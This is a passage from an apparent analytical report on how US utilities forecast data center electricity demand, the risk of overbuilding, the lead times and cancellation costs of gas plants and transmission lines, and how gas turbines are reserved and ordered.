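PJM's new question about duplicates should catch some of them, but developers have little reason to disclose a duplicate if they might lose their place by doing so. The question also won't catch duplication across developers. Three developers may each plan a site for the same Microsoft contract, and each can truthfully answer that it has filed only once. PJM cannot find this overlap by comparing the names on the requests. It can only compare the total with an outside estimate of how many data centers the industry will build.

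In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential customers, objected that the utilities' combined requests far exceeded recent national forecasts and that the utilities used widely varying standards for deciding which projects to include. A 500 MW project could therefore raise the forecast in one utility's territory but not in another's.

### What remained of AEP Ohio's 30 gigawatts

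AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because its grid was short of capacity. By 2025 developers had expressed interest in more than 30 gigawatts (GW). State regulators approved stricter terms that July, including the 85 percent minimum payment. According to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, AEP Ohio told the regulators in February 2026 that developers had since paid for studies of 13 GW at 36 sites and signed contracts for 5.6 GW.

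Even 5.6 GW is a lot for AEP Ohio, whose peak demand has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years. The utility also had contracts for 12.2 GW from before the change, which brings the total to 17.9 GW. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that supporters credit the new rules with more accurate forecasts.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members also pay for the grid, disputes the improvement. Evans reported in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the association's president, Ryan Augsburger, said the 30 GW was a claim made to the media and that AEP had never used it as a planning forecast. AEP's documents largely support this. In an earlier submission, AEP began with about 35 GW of Ohio requests, kept only customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign, and then counted 60 percent of what was left. Its September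 2025 submission included 11.1 GW of unsigned Ohio projects, or 85 percent of the 13 GW in paid studies. The planning figure for those projects therefore fell from 11.1 GW to 5.6 GW at most, a large correction but much smaller than the drop from 30 GW.

The manufacturers also said AEP was still overstating demand by at least 3.3 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. They objected that AEP treated the 85 percent minimum payment as guaranteed demand. The difference between 85 and 60 percent of 13 GW is about 3.3 GW, so the manufacturers may have applied AEP's older figure of 60 percent to the same projects.

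The older contracts make up 12.2 GW, or 68 percent, of the total but have drawn less attention. AEP Ohio currently exempts customers who signed them from the new terms, so these contracts have not gone through the process that cut 13 GW to 5.6 GW. AEP expects all 17.9 GW to be in service by 2035. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a brief that opposes the stricter terms, puts data center demand in Ohio at no more than 3.7 GW by 2030, based on signed agreements. AEP's September 2025 submission projected that its Ohio territory would add 7.6 GW by then, including some industrial demand.

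AEP included unsigned customers, arguing that leaving them out makes planning circular. Presumably it meant that customers in a crowded area cannot sign until the utility has planned a line, and the utility has no grounds to plan one until they sign. Charging for the study eases the problem, but forecasters still have to estimate from experience what share of studied projects will lead to contracts. In Ohio, that share was 43 percent.

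### Georgia Power and PG&E

A mistaken forecast matters more in Georgia, where Georgia Power owns power plants as well as wires and can put new plants into its rate base. The cost of those plants remains even if the demand doesn't arrive. Georgia Power's figure for potential new demand rose from 12 to 36.5 GW, of which 34.6 GW came from large loads (single customers with very large connections). The total included prospective customers who had not signed contracts. In December 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission approved about 10 GW of new capacity, which is a little over a quarter of that total but still a very large addition for one state.

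The California utility PG&E had 9.6 GW of data center projects in its pipeline in late 2025, but only 1.6 GW had reached final engineering, according to Energy Central's *PG&E avoids ‘big bets’ as data center demand softens*. The pipeline had shrunk by 400 MW since June. A utility's headline figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these stages it refers to.

### National forecasts for 2030

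Every year, American utilities and grid operators send federal regulators their forecasts of peak demand. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* added them up and found that forecast five-year growth had risen from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 38 GW, then 64 GW, then 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW.

The consultancy compared this with market analysts' reports and concluded that the data center part was probably about 25 GW too high. Other researchers start from computing capacity or annual energy. The S&P Global outlook in Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026) covers the whole power supply.

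| Forecast | Figure for 2030 | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Utility filings, totaled by Grid Strategies | 90 GW more peak demand from data centers than in 2025 | Customers' requests, which each utility filters in its own way |
| Market analysts, as read by Grid Strategies | About 65 GW more | Published market research |
| EPRI | 56–132 GW of computing capacity, 9–17 percent of electricity use | Existing, unfinished and announced sites |
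| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 11.8 percent of electricity use (range 9.5–15.3) | Planned shipments of computing equipment |
| S&P Global, as summarized by Morgan Lewis | Up to 5,200 TWh of generation, from 4,400 in 2026 | Growth in all demand, led by data centers |

Converted to gigawatts, the unit used in the utility filings, EPRI's energy figures imply that data centers will draw an average of 43 to 90 GW in 2030, up 22 to 69 GW from about 21 GW in 2024. Peak demand would have to exceed average demand by nearly a third for even the 69 GW increase to match the utilities' 90 GW.

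Much of the gap could come from utilities counting contracted capacity that customers don't use. If the 90 GW were contracted capacity and customers used 70 percent of it, the share PJM assumes, demand would rise by 63 GW, close to the analysts' figure. Grid Strategies lists several possible causes, including projects that never finish, limits on supply, and wrong start dates.

Duplicate requests cannot explain all of the increase in forecasts, however. EPRI doesn't simply add up developers' requests, yet it raised its 2030 projections by about 60 percent between 2024 and its latest report.

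In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026), Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 33.8 GW due in 2027 across 20 leading states and 62.2 GW of net additions nationwide in 2028. That is 96 GW in two years, more than the utilities expect from data centers in five. By comparison, nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, according to figures in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The analysts may be right about 2027, since about three-quarters of that year's capacity was already under construction by November 2026, but most of the 2028 capacity had not been started.

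### How earlier forecasts turned out

Utilities have often overestimated growth in demand. In the 1970s, the American power industry lowered its ten-year forecast nearly every year and still set it too high. Juan Pablo Carvallo and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later checked the mid-2000s plans of 12 utilities in the western United States. Most had overestimated growth in both energy use and peak demand, largely because they expected the economy to grow faster than it did.

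The record of data center forecasts is still short. In its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report*, PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast of data center demand with actual demand that July. The figures for each utility area add up to a forecast of 8.2 GW and actual demand of 7.7 GW, so the forecast was about 6 percent too high. It was 12 percent too high in Dominion's area, which had almost two-thirds of the demand (5,563 MW against 4,970), and 2 percent too low in AEP's area. PJM published the forecast only about six months before the peak, when most of the data centers that would be running already existed, so the small error is reassuring only about short-term forecasts.

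Forecasts for later years have moved much more. In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast of peak demand in 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because of stricter vetting of large customers, but raised its long-term growth rate. It now expects peak demand of 222 GW in 2036, 65.7 GW more than in 2026 (PA Environment Daily, 2026). The stricter rules have lowered the forecast for years in which PJM requires a signed contract, while growth in later years depends more on projects without one.

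AEP told PJM that data centers had made demand growth more concentrated, less connected to the wider economy and harder to predict with traditional methods. Suppose ten data centers of 1 GW each have asked a utility for power, and each has a 50 percent chance of being built. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the utility should expect 5 GW, and most outcomes will fall between about 3 and 7 GW. But if all ten depend on the same thing, such as investors' willingness to finance AI, the utility may get 10 GW or none. The average is still 5 GW, but a plan built around it would be 5 GW too high or too low. A sell-off in AI shares could affect many projects at once, and none of the discounts described so far accounts for this risk.

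### Whether utilities are likely to build too much

There are three main arguments that the demand forecasts are too high: many requests are duplicates, AI companies may not earn enough to pay for the requested capacity, and better chips and models may need less power.

The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the first, at least for forecasts. That autumn, utilities in PJM's region lowered their forecasts for large customers. PJM had been planning a special purchase of 6,800 MW of capacity as a backstop for data center demand, but analysts at the bank Jefferies said it might now need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The 6,170 MW reduction is only about 4 percent of PJM's peak demand, so a small change in a forecast can remove most of the case for a particular purchase. *PJM urged to delay base capacity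 auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast.

If the utilities made these cuts in their September submissions, the cuts came before the sell-off and probably reflect better vetting. In that case, the duplicate requests inflated the forecast for a while but disappeared before anyone built a plant for them. Utilities that do not charge for a place in the queue have less protection against duplicate requests.

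Predictions of weak AI demand have proved less accurate. In 2025 IEEFA, an energy research institute, warned of overbuilding because SoftBank had not yet signed any financing for the first $100 billion of Stargate, a data center venture, and because Microsoft had begun to predict a surplus of data centers. By August 2026 a Stargate campus stood in Abilene, Texas, and in October Microsoft raised its spending plan. A stronger argument, made in Heatmap, is that chips lose value so quickly that a tenant may have to replace them several times during one lease, and a tenant without the cash may leave. CoreWeave's difficulties in the autumn make this a concern for utilities whose customers depend on neoclouds. It is less of a concern where Amazon or Google is paying.

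More efficient models have not reduced total electricity use so far. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a much faster rise than for all data centers, according to IEA figures cited by Energy Central. Electricity use in 2035 is still uncertain. Engineers can design a power plant to run for 30 years, but nobody knows how much power a given amount of computing will need even ten years from now.

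Those who doubt that utilities will overbuild point first to signed contracts, but a signed contract does not ensure that the state will let the utility connect the customer. AEP told PJM that contracts requiring customers to take or pay for power backed 77 percent of its projects through 2030. Five months later, AEP said it had customer agreements for 56 GW across all its states, twice as much as in October 2025. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* reports that AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called these gigawatts "not speculative". But MarketBeat's *American Electric Power Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that 36 GW of them were letters of agreement in Texas, where the governor stopped new data center connections on August 3.

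Shortages may also limit overbuilding, because developers can't finish power plants until the equipment arrives. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, also threaten data center projects, even those backed by large technology companies. If a data center is delayed longer than the plant meant to supply it, the plant will be partly idle, at least for a time.

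Waiting for a connection also encourages developers to generate their own power. Owens and Bazilian (2026), in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, write that a meaningful share of new data centers may supply some or all of their own electricity by the end of the decade. A utility's forecast can then be wrong even if the developer builds the data center as planned. By mid-2026 developers had proposed 189 GW of gas capacity for use at data center sites, about double the total six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, who compiled the figures, said it was nearly impossible to tell which proposals had a real chance. A planned 17 GW campus at Amarillo, Texas, had no tenant or buildings when Energy Central described it in 2026, and its chief executive had left.

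New demand from sources other than data centers could use some of the surplus. These sources account for about 76 GW of the 166 GW in the utilities' national forecast. But this demand isn't certain either, since PJM lowered its estimates for electric vehicles and economic growth in January 2026.

Plant retirements probably offer the best protection against a surplus in the next few years. S&P Global's *What Are the Key Trends Shaping the US Grid in 2026?* (2026) puts planned additions for the year at more than 90 GW, but nearly all of that is solar, batteries and wind. Gas capacity would grow by only 1.7 GW after retirements, while owners plan to close more than 4 GW of coal plants. Fuel-burning capacity, which can run for days at a time, would therefore fall by more than 2 GW. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also attributes rising prices and reliability concerns in PJM to retirements,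 slow construction and growing demand.

On this evidence, forecasts are probably too high, but a surplus of plants before 2028 is unlikely. The risk is greater around 2030, when plants that utilities approve now will open.

### What "at risk" means after the November 2026 elections

The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned data centers face new risk after the elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The projects at risk are concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Voters approved dozens of local measures against data centers and elected Democrats who had campaigned on reining them in (Canary Media, 2026, *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers*).

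Exposure normally means how much a change could affect, without estimating how much it will. Read this way, Orennia's 191 GW is planned capacity in places where the election may bring new rules. That is more than twice the 90 GW of data center growth that utilities expect by 2030, so it must include many projects that utilities do not expect to serve by then, if ever.

Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, reported that the research firm BloombergNEF considered a fifth of planned American capacity at risk of delay from the Texas order alone. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, used a database of projects to estimate the share of planned data centers that new governors could affect. Thomas expects pauses and new regulations in some of the largest markets, but calls it misleading to describe the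 results as the end of the boom.

To work out how much demand it could lose, a utility also has to estimate what share of the projects developers would have built without the new rules, and what share of those the rules would stop. If developers would have built 40 percent of the 191 GW, about the share of Ohio's paid studies that led to contracts, and the rules stopped a quarter of that, the loss would be 19 GW. That is still a lot of power, but only a tenth of the headline figure. A one-year pause might only postpone most of that demand.

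In Texas the risk also predates the vote. McGuireWoods (2026) describes the August order as a moratorium on new data center connections while ERCOT, the state's grid operator, and the state utility commission carry out an audit. ERCOT was to report in mid-December. According to Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*, the audit is mainly a risk for customers who do not answer its questions. In Ohio, both candidates for governor had supported some form of conditional halt, so the risk there did not depend on who won.

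The Texas audit could also improve the forecast. Developers with several requests for the same project will have to give ERCOT information about each one, and some may withdraw requests instead. Barkin and colleagues, writing before the vote, saw a prolonged freeze in Texas as the biggest threat to American construction in 2028. A short freeze might reduce the number of requests, as the study fee did in Ohio.

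## How long power plants and transmission lines take, and what stopping them costs

A utility can revise its load forecast every year, but it may need another five years to finish a power plant it justified with an earlier forecast. Over those years, the cost of canceling the plant rises from almost nothing to nearly its full price, so a fall in demand does much less damage before construction starts than three years after.

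### A gas plant from plan to first power

On November 17, 2026, six weeks into the AI sell-off, West Virginia's Public Service Commission allowed two FirstEnergy utilities, Mon Power and Potomac Edison, to build a 1,200 MW gas plant at Maidsville, next to one of their coal plants. The Intermountain's *PSC approves plan for gas-fired power plant* (2026) puts the cost at $2.48 billion. The combined-cycle plant will use waste heat from its gas turbines to make steam for another turbine, which produces more electricity from the same fuel.

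The case for the plant depends heavily on one customer. *Direct Testimony of Anthony Star* (2026), written for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposed the plant, notes that the utilities' forecast includes a proposed 1,012 MW data center. The two utilities have about 3,000 MW of demand today. They expect to be short by 116 MW of capacity in 2029 and 1,083 MW in 2045, so most of the shortage would disappear without the data center. Star considers the data center too speculative to justify the plant. Chris Beam, FirstEnergy's president for West Virginia and Maryland, answers that the company will own the plant and sell the power to its customers.

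| Stage | At Maidsville | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| Resource plan | Filed October 2025 | Several months to a year of preparation |
| State approval | February to November 2026 | About 400 days in West Virginia |
| Environmental permits | Needed before construction | 12 to 18 months |
| Grid connection | Application made in April 2026 | One to two years at PJM |
| Gas supply | Contract to follow competitive bids | One to three years if it needs a new pipeline |
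| Turbines | Reserved by November 2026 | Several years from order to delivery |
| Construction | 2027 to 2031 | Three to four years |
| First power | By the end of 2031 | Several months of testing |

Many of these stages overlap, so the whole process should take a little over six years, compared with the eight to ten years that Klaus and MacCarthy give for large projects. The site already has a power station, and the new connection to the grid is less than a mile long. Nolting (2026) reports in *Construction on FirstEnergy's $2.48 billion natural gas plant, solar projects* that the utilities also asked for a quicker review, and the commission decided in 277 days.

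The approval also covers 70 MW of solar power at three other sites, for $182 million. Mon Power and Potomac Edison (2026) published a yearly budget for the gas and solar projects together:

| By the end of | Stage of the gas plant | Spent so far | Share of total | Still unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | State approval | $70 million | 3% | $2,590 million |
| 2027 | Construction begins | $385 million | 14% | $2,275 million |
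| 2028 | Construction | $955 million | 36% | $1,705 million |
| 2029 | Construction | $1,610 million | 61% | $1,050 million |
| 2030 | Construction | $2,160 million | 81% | $500 million |
| 2031 | Plant opens | $2,545 million | 96% | $115 million |
| 2032 | Final payments | $2,660 million | 100% | None |

Cancelling is cheap until construction begins in 2027, and by the end of 2029 the utilities will have spent most of the money. They will reach the point of no return earlier than the table suggests, however, because they sign contracts before they pay the bills. Suppose that at the end of 2027 the contracts require them to pay a quarter of the unspent $2,275 million if they cancel. Stopping would then cost $385 million plus about $569 million, or 36 percent of the budget. The utilities would have committed as much as they expect to have spent a year later. (The quarter is only an illustration,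 as the actual terms are not public.)

The decision to stop also depends on how much is left to spend. At the end of 2030, another $500 million would complete a plant that could sell power across PJM's region for 30 years. Even if the data center never came, finishing the plant would probably be better than stopping, although the utilities might regret having started.

Star reports that the utilities estimated the gas plant's direct construction costs at $1.72 billion, with an accuracy range from 30 percent below that figure to 50 percent above it. At the top of the range, the plant's total cost would be about $3.3 billion if its other costs stayed the same.

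### A transmission line from plan to operation

A transmission line can spend longer in planning than a gas plant does. One example is the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a 67-mile, 500-kilovolt line north and west of Baltimore. PJM's board approved it in December 2023 as part of a package of about $5 billion, needed mainly because data center demand was growing in northern Virginia and older power plants were closing. The New Jersey company PSEG won the right to build the line for an estimated $424 million and was due to finish by June 2027.

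PSEG spent 2024 choosing a route and holding public meetings, and applied to Maryland's Public Service Commission on the last day of that year. Many landowners refused to let its surveyors on their land, so in 2025 the company went to federal court to gain access. The commission scheduled its decision for early 2027, only a few months before PJM wanted the line in service. A project like this typically takes one to two years in regional planning, another year to choose a route, one to two years in state review and two to three years to build. Buying the land overlaps with the review and construction, and a line that crosses several states needs approval from each.

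Before construction, a developer spends mostly on engineers, lawyers and surveys, with some on land, and this spending can be a small share of the project's cost. PJM approved the Potomac-Appalachian Transmission Highline (PATH), a 765-kilovolt line, in 2007, and its estimated cost later reached about $2 billion. Demand then fell in the recession, and PJM suspended the project in 2011 and cancelled it in 2012. The developers had spent about $121 million, or 6 percent of the estimated cost, and asked federal regulators to let them recover it from customers.

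PATH shows that a long approval process can protect customers from overbuilding. If the states had approved the route quickly, the developers might have built much of the line before PJM cancelled it. But PATH also shows how slowly planners react, because PJM did not cancel the line until three years after the recession had ended.

Planners also have reasons to choose large lines. According to Data Center Frontier's *Transmission at the Breaking Point* (2026), matching a single 765-kilovolt line would take six to ten 230-kilovolt lines, and the larger line costs much less per unit of energy. That saving depends on power actually flowing, and a half-built line carries none. In 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered planners to look 20 years ahead and compare several scenarios, which should help them avoid relying on a single forecast. However, every region has had its deadline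 extended, and some projects planned under the new rules may not win approval until well into the 2030s.

Klaus and MacCarthy write that Dominion used to build about two substations a year but had 50 under construction in late 2025 to serve data centers. A substation beside a data center is quicker to build than a long transmission line, but harder to use for anyone else if that customer leaves.

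### How the technologies compare

A utility's risk also depends on the technology it chooses. The lead times below are typical American figures, but individual projects vary widely.

| Technology | Lead time | Smallest useful unit | Pausing or reusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | About a year to build, plus the grid connection | A few megawatts | Easy to add in blocks; owners can sell or move the containers |
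| Solar | One to two years to build, plus the grid connection | A few megawatts | Easy to stop between sites; finished panels need no fuel and can sell to anyone |
| Gas turbines without a steam unit | Three to five years, mostly waiting for equipment | One turbine, about 50 to 400 MW | Owners can resell a turbine before installation or keep a finished plant as backup |
| Combined-cycle gas | Five to seven years | About 400 to 1,200 MW | Hard to pause once construction is under way |
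| Nuclear restart | Three to four years | One existing reactor, about 600 to 850 MW | Owners can pause repairs but must keep paying staff |
| New reactor | Ten years or more | 300 MW for a small design, about 1,100 MW for a large one | Hardest to pause; most of the work is of no use elsewhere |

Batteries and solar can be built quickly, but a long wait for a grid connection can delay them. Tesla installed a 100 MW battery in South Australia in 2017 within 100 days of signing the grid agreement. In the United States, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to first selling power commercially. A developer that already has a connection can respond to demand much faster than one that has to apply.

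Batteries and solar also don't supply steady power on their own. A battery usually runs for about four hours before it needs recharging, and solar panels produce nothing at night, while a data center draws power around the clock. The 70 MW of solar in West Virginia will produce roughly 15 MW on average over a year, while the utilities expect the gas plant to run at 85 percent of capacity. Quick additions can still help in the hours when supply is tightest. Utility Dive's newsletter *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026) cites an industry reliability body's finding that American and Canadian grids had gained 26.2 GW of peak resources since the previous winter, partly from batteries and gas.

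Few utilities can restart a nuclear reactor, because few own a closed one that has not been dismantled. Constellation announced in September 2024 that it would reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. It first aimed for 2028, then moved the target up to 2027. Google and the energy company NextEra announced a similar plan in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a target of early 2029. Both owners had a signed customer before the main spending began, which protects them better than a demand forecast would.

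Small reactors might eventually make nuclear power easier to build in steps, but they are still mostly conventional construction projects. Howland (2026) reports in *GE Vernova sees 5-10 year window for getting SMR costs down* that Scott Strazik, the head of GE Vernova, said only about 10 percent of the cost of the company's four-reactor project near Toronto came from factory production. The rest comes from work at the site. Strazik wants to raise the factory share to 50 percent. That would also make cancellation cheaper, since a manufacturer can sell a finished component to another customer, unlike a concrete foundation.

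Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise told Utility Dive that he expects these differences to decide what survives a downturn. If data centers stop paying, he said, utilities will probably cut gas plants from their resource plans but keep solar and batteries, which are cheaper to build and useful even with slower growth. This is plausible for gas plants that are still only planned, but a utility that has already spent two-thirds of the money has much less reason to stop.

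### Who can stop a project, and how often they look again

A utility can cancel its own plant at any time if its managers accept the loss or expect regulators to let them pass it on to customers. A state commission can refuse a certificate because the plant is unnecessary, too expensive or worse than an alternative. Environmental agencies can refuse permits, local governments can refuse land use approval, and a court can overturn any of these decisions if officials failed to follow the law. The grid operator can also withdraw a regional transmission line from its plan, as PJM did with PATH.

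In late October 2026, the owners of a proposed $1 billion gas plant in Superior, Wisconsin, abandoned the project. State regulators had approved the plant in 2020, but the city refused local approvals and opponents challenged the state's decision in court, according to *Superior Gas Plant Plan Abandoned After Indigenous, Environmental Opposition* (Kaeding, 2026). The Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge, but by then the delays had caused air, wetland and construction permits to expire. Minnesota Power, one of the plant's backers, withdrew in December 2025. The owners had not started construction, the expensive part of the project.

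Some opponents have more success when a utility is still seeking approval. In September 2026, Minnesota's regulators rejected Minnesota Power's request to build another gas plant and told the company to keep investigating alternatives, according to Fresh Energy's *Minnesota Power ordered to continue investigating alternatives to new gas plant* (2026). Fresh Energy, which campaigns for clean energy, welcomed the decision. A utility refused at this stage loses little more than the cost of preparing its case.

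The checks on a power plant are weaker after it is approved. West Virginia's commission told the Maidsville utilities to report on progress and costs in their January 2027 filings and to give at least 30 days' notice before construction begins. The filings and the notice are probably the commission's best opportunities to reconsider, because planned spending rises from $70 million in 2026 to $315 million in 2027. But neither step requires the commission to approve the plant again.

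Regular reviews do not guarantee that anyone will stop a troubled project. While Georgia Power built two reactors at Plant Vogtle, state regulators reviewed the work every six months. The main contractor, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and that December the regulators voted to continue. The company had spent billions of dollars by then, which strengthened the case for finishing. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

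Many states require utilities to file a full resource plan every two or three years, while technology companies report their spending and profits every quarter, so investors see eight to twelve sets of results between plans. Mon Power and Potomac Edison filed their last plan in October 2025 and will not file another until 2030, after about 20 sets of results. Under their budget, they will have spent 61 percent of the money before 2030 and 81 percent by the end of that year.

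The utilities did not wait that long to raise their forecast. In the October 2025 plan, they counted 273 MW of the proposed data center's demand. Four months later, in the application for the gas plant, they counted all 1,012 MW. Georgia Power also went back to its regulators in 2023, little more than a year after they had approved a three-year plan, because it expected faster growth. A utility has a reason to return early when it expects more demand, since new plants enlarge its rate base, but it has no similar reason when it expects less.

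A settlement the utilities signed in May 2026 may give West Virginia some protection. They agreed to file updated load forecasts every year, and to model lower demand in the 2030 plan if their main forecast includes large customers that have not committed to come. The commission could learn from the yearly forecasts that the data center has gone, but it would still have to act before all the money was spent.

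### Building in stages

A developer can reduce the risk by splitting a project into several decisions, each of which commits only part of the money. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, has done this with a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. It obtained a permit for the site in 2019, before choosing a reactor. Its board then released money for design and licensing in steps, up to a total of $350 million by 2024, and TVA applied for a construction permit in 2025. By November 2026 it had the construction permit but had "not yet decided" whether to build, according to Utility Dive's newsletter. If TVA builds the reactor, it will need another license to operate it.

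TVA has therefore spent money to shorten the wait if it decides to build. This approach is slow, and seven years after the first permit the site still has no reactor. It works best where preparation takes a long time but costs little compared with construction, as with reactors and transmission lines.

A utility can also build a gas plant in stages, installing the gas turbines first, running them on their own, and adding the steam unit when a customer's demand appears. Until then, the plant burns more fuel for each unit of electricity. Solar and battery projects are easier to split up. The three West Virginia solar sites are 8.4, 11.5 and 50 MW, and the utilities expect to open them between 2027 and 2030, so the utilities could drop one without affecting the others.

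Economies of scale discourage utilities from adding capacity in small steps. For the Maidsville plant, the utilities considered a larger turbine that would add 150 MW for $100 million, Star reports. That is about $0.7 million per megawatt, a third of the average cost for the 1,200 MW plant. Customers would be better off with the larger plant if the demand arrives, but otherwise nobody would need the extra capacity.

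Star recommended a different kind of staging, in which the data center would have to sign a contract with minimum payments, collateral and exit fees before the utilities spent heavily. The commission would then rely on a customer's financial commitment instead of a forecast. But the developer may want a firm date for the power before signing, as with AEP's new lines in Ohio.

### What a utility loses by waiting

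Delaying a plant to wait for better information can raise its cost and disrupt its schedule, even if the utilities can still cancel it. If construction costs rise by 5 percent a year, delaying the Maidsville plant for one year would add about $124 million. The utilities might also lose the turbine delivery dates they paid to reserve, and would have to ask PJM to change the grid connection schedule. Permits can also expire, as they did in Wisconsin.

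Tax rules can make a delay even more expensive. Star notes that the West Virginia solar projects could receive a federal tax credit worth 50 percent of their cost if the utilities started construction by July 4, 2026, or finished by the end of 2027. Missing both dates could cost up to about $91 million on $182 million of spending. The commission approved the projects more than four months after the first date, so any site that opens after 2027 qualifies only if the utilities had done enough work on it by July 4, 2026.

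The greatest loss from stopping a power plant may be the electricity it would have supplied. Brattle's *Outlook for Energy Storage in PJM* (2025) projects little new gas capacity in the region through 2030, while PJM's summer peak will grow by 16 GW by 2028 if all the demand in its 2025 forecast materializes. The Maidsville utilities expect a shortage to begin in 2029, two years before their plant opens. A further delay would force them to buy more power on the market, possibly when other utilities are short too.

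McKinsey's *Powering AI* describes data center demand as relatively certain until 2030 and much less so afterward, when companies may replace old chips with more efficient ones instead of constructing new buildings. The report seems to overstate the certainty up to 2030, since forecasts for that year differ widely. Still, the difference between the two periods matters for any plant approved now. Maidsville is due to open at the end of 2031, too late to do much about the shortage expected by 2030, and it will depend on demand in the less predictable years that follow.

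### Whether utilities cut their plans in late 2026

FirstEnergy did not slow down during the sell-off. In late November it was preparing to start work at Maidsville, and Beam said growing demand might require more plants (Woods, 2026, *FirstEnergy expects to build more facilities after Monongalia County plant is approved*). TVA announced a $1.7 billion data center deal that month. Kaeding reports that Wisconsin regulators had recently approved two more gas plants in the south of the state, where utilities were preparing for a 40 percent rise in electricity demand by 2032.

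The cancelled gas plant in Superior is a poor example of a utility reacting to the sell-off. Its owners told the state they were cancelling it on October 28, three weeks after AI shares began to fall, but the project had been in trouble for years and Minnesota Power had left it the previous December. Minnesota rejected another gas plant before the sell-off.

PJM scaled back its planned backstop purchase of capacity that autumn, probably because utilities had already removed weak or duplicate requests from their forecasts. James Burke, the chief executive of the merchant generator Vistra, also blamed inflated requests on speculation by developers, not on the stock market. He said the company had been making this point "for some time" (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

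These examples cover only a few of the many companies that plan American power plants, and others may have postponed projects without announcing it. A utility that changed its plans in November would often have no reason to publish the new ones before its annual results in February 2027, when many American utilities update their spending programs.

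## How gas turbines are reserved, ordered and cancelled

Utilities and developers pay for gas turbines years before they need them, because three manufacturers make most of the world's large ones and have already sold several years of production. GE Vernova has the longest queue, ahead of Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Mon Power and Potomac Edison had already reserved turbines for the Maidsville plant when West Virginia approved it. If demand weakens, how quickly the queues shrink will depend on how much buyers lose by cancelling.

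### From reservation to delivery

A buyer usually begins with a slot reservation, a paid agreement that holds a place in the maker's production schedule. Press reports put the deposit at 20 to 25 percent of the equipment price, but the contracts are private and the share probably varies between makers and customers. After reserving a slot, the buyer can choose a site, apply for permits and arrange financing before committing to pay the rest.

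When the buyer is ready, it signs a firm order that sets the model and delivery date, and it pays in stages. The maker buys the large forgings and castings, then machines, assembles, tests and ships the turbine. By then the buyer has usually paid most of the price, and it pays the rest once the turbine passes its tests on site.

Some buyers place firm orders without reserving first. In the second quarter of 2025, GE Vernova signed contracts for 9 GW, 7 GW as reservations and 2 GW as firm orders, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Buyers also converted 3 GW of older reservations into orders.

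Reports generally describe reservation deposits as non-refundable. A firm order normally has a schedule of cancellation charges, which rise as the maker spends money on the machine and approach the full price by the time it ships. A buyer may also be able to transfer its slot, usually with the maker's consent. The maker has little reason to object while it has a waiting list, though it may prefer to take the slot back and sell it at a higher price.

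### What the deposit buys

A reservation works like a financial option, because the deposit buys the right, but not the duty, to purchase a turbine later. Suppose a turbine costs $200 million and the deposit is 20 percent. Having paid $40 million, the buyer owes another $160 million if it goes ahead and nothing if it withdraws. The deposit is gone either way, so the buyer should withdraw only if:

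**value of the turbine < agreed price × (1 − deposit share)**

In this example, the turbine would have to be worth less than $160 million, both in the buyer's own plant and to anyone who might take over the slot.

Rising prices make that less likely. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that its equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20 percent above those of late 2025. If the $200 million turbine now costs a new buyer $240 million, its price would have to drop by a third before the first buyer gains by withdrawing. A developer whose data center falls through would do better to sell the slot, if the contract allows it, and the order would then pass to another buyer. But a price drop of a third would give many buyers a reason to cancel at about the same time.

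The example assumes that a reservation fixes the price. GE Vernova's reservations seem to do this at least in part, since GE Vernova (2025) reported that they had a higher average price than the firm orders on its books.

A deposit of this size is much better evidence of demand than a request for a grid connection. In the earlier example, a cost of $12 million per request was enough to make a developer apply to one utility instead of several. Few developers would put down $40 million for a turbine they don't expect to use, although one that expected prices to keep rising might.

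### How many years of work the makers have

In mid-2026, GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines under contract, made up of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. In the second quarter it signed agreements for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. Its factories had just reached a rate of 20 GW a year.

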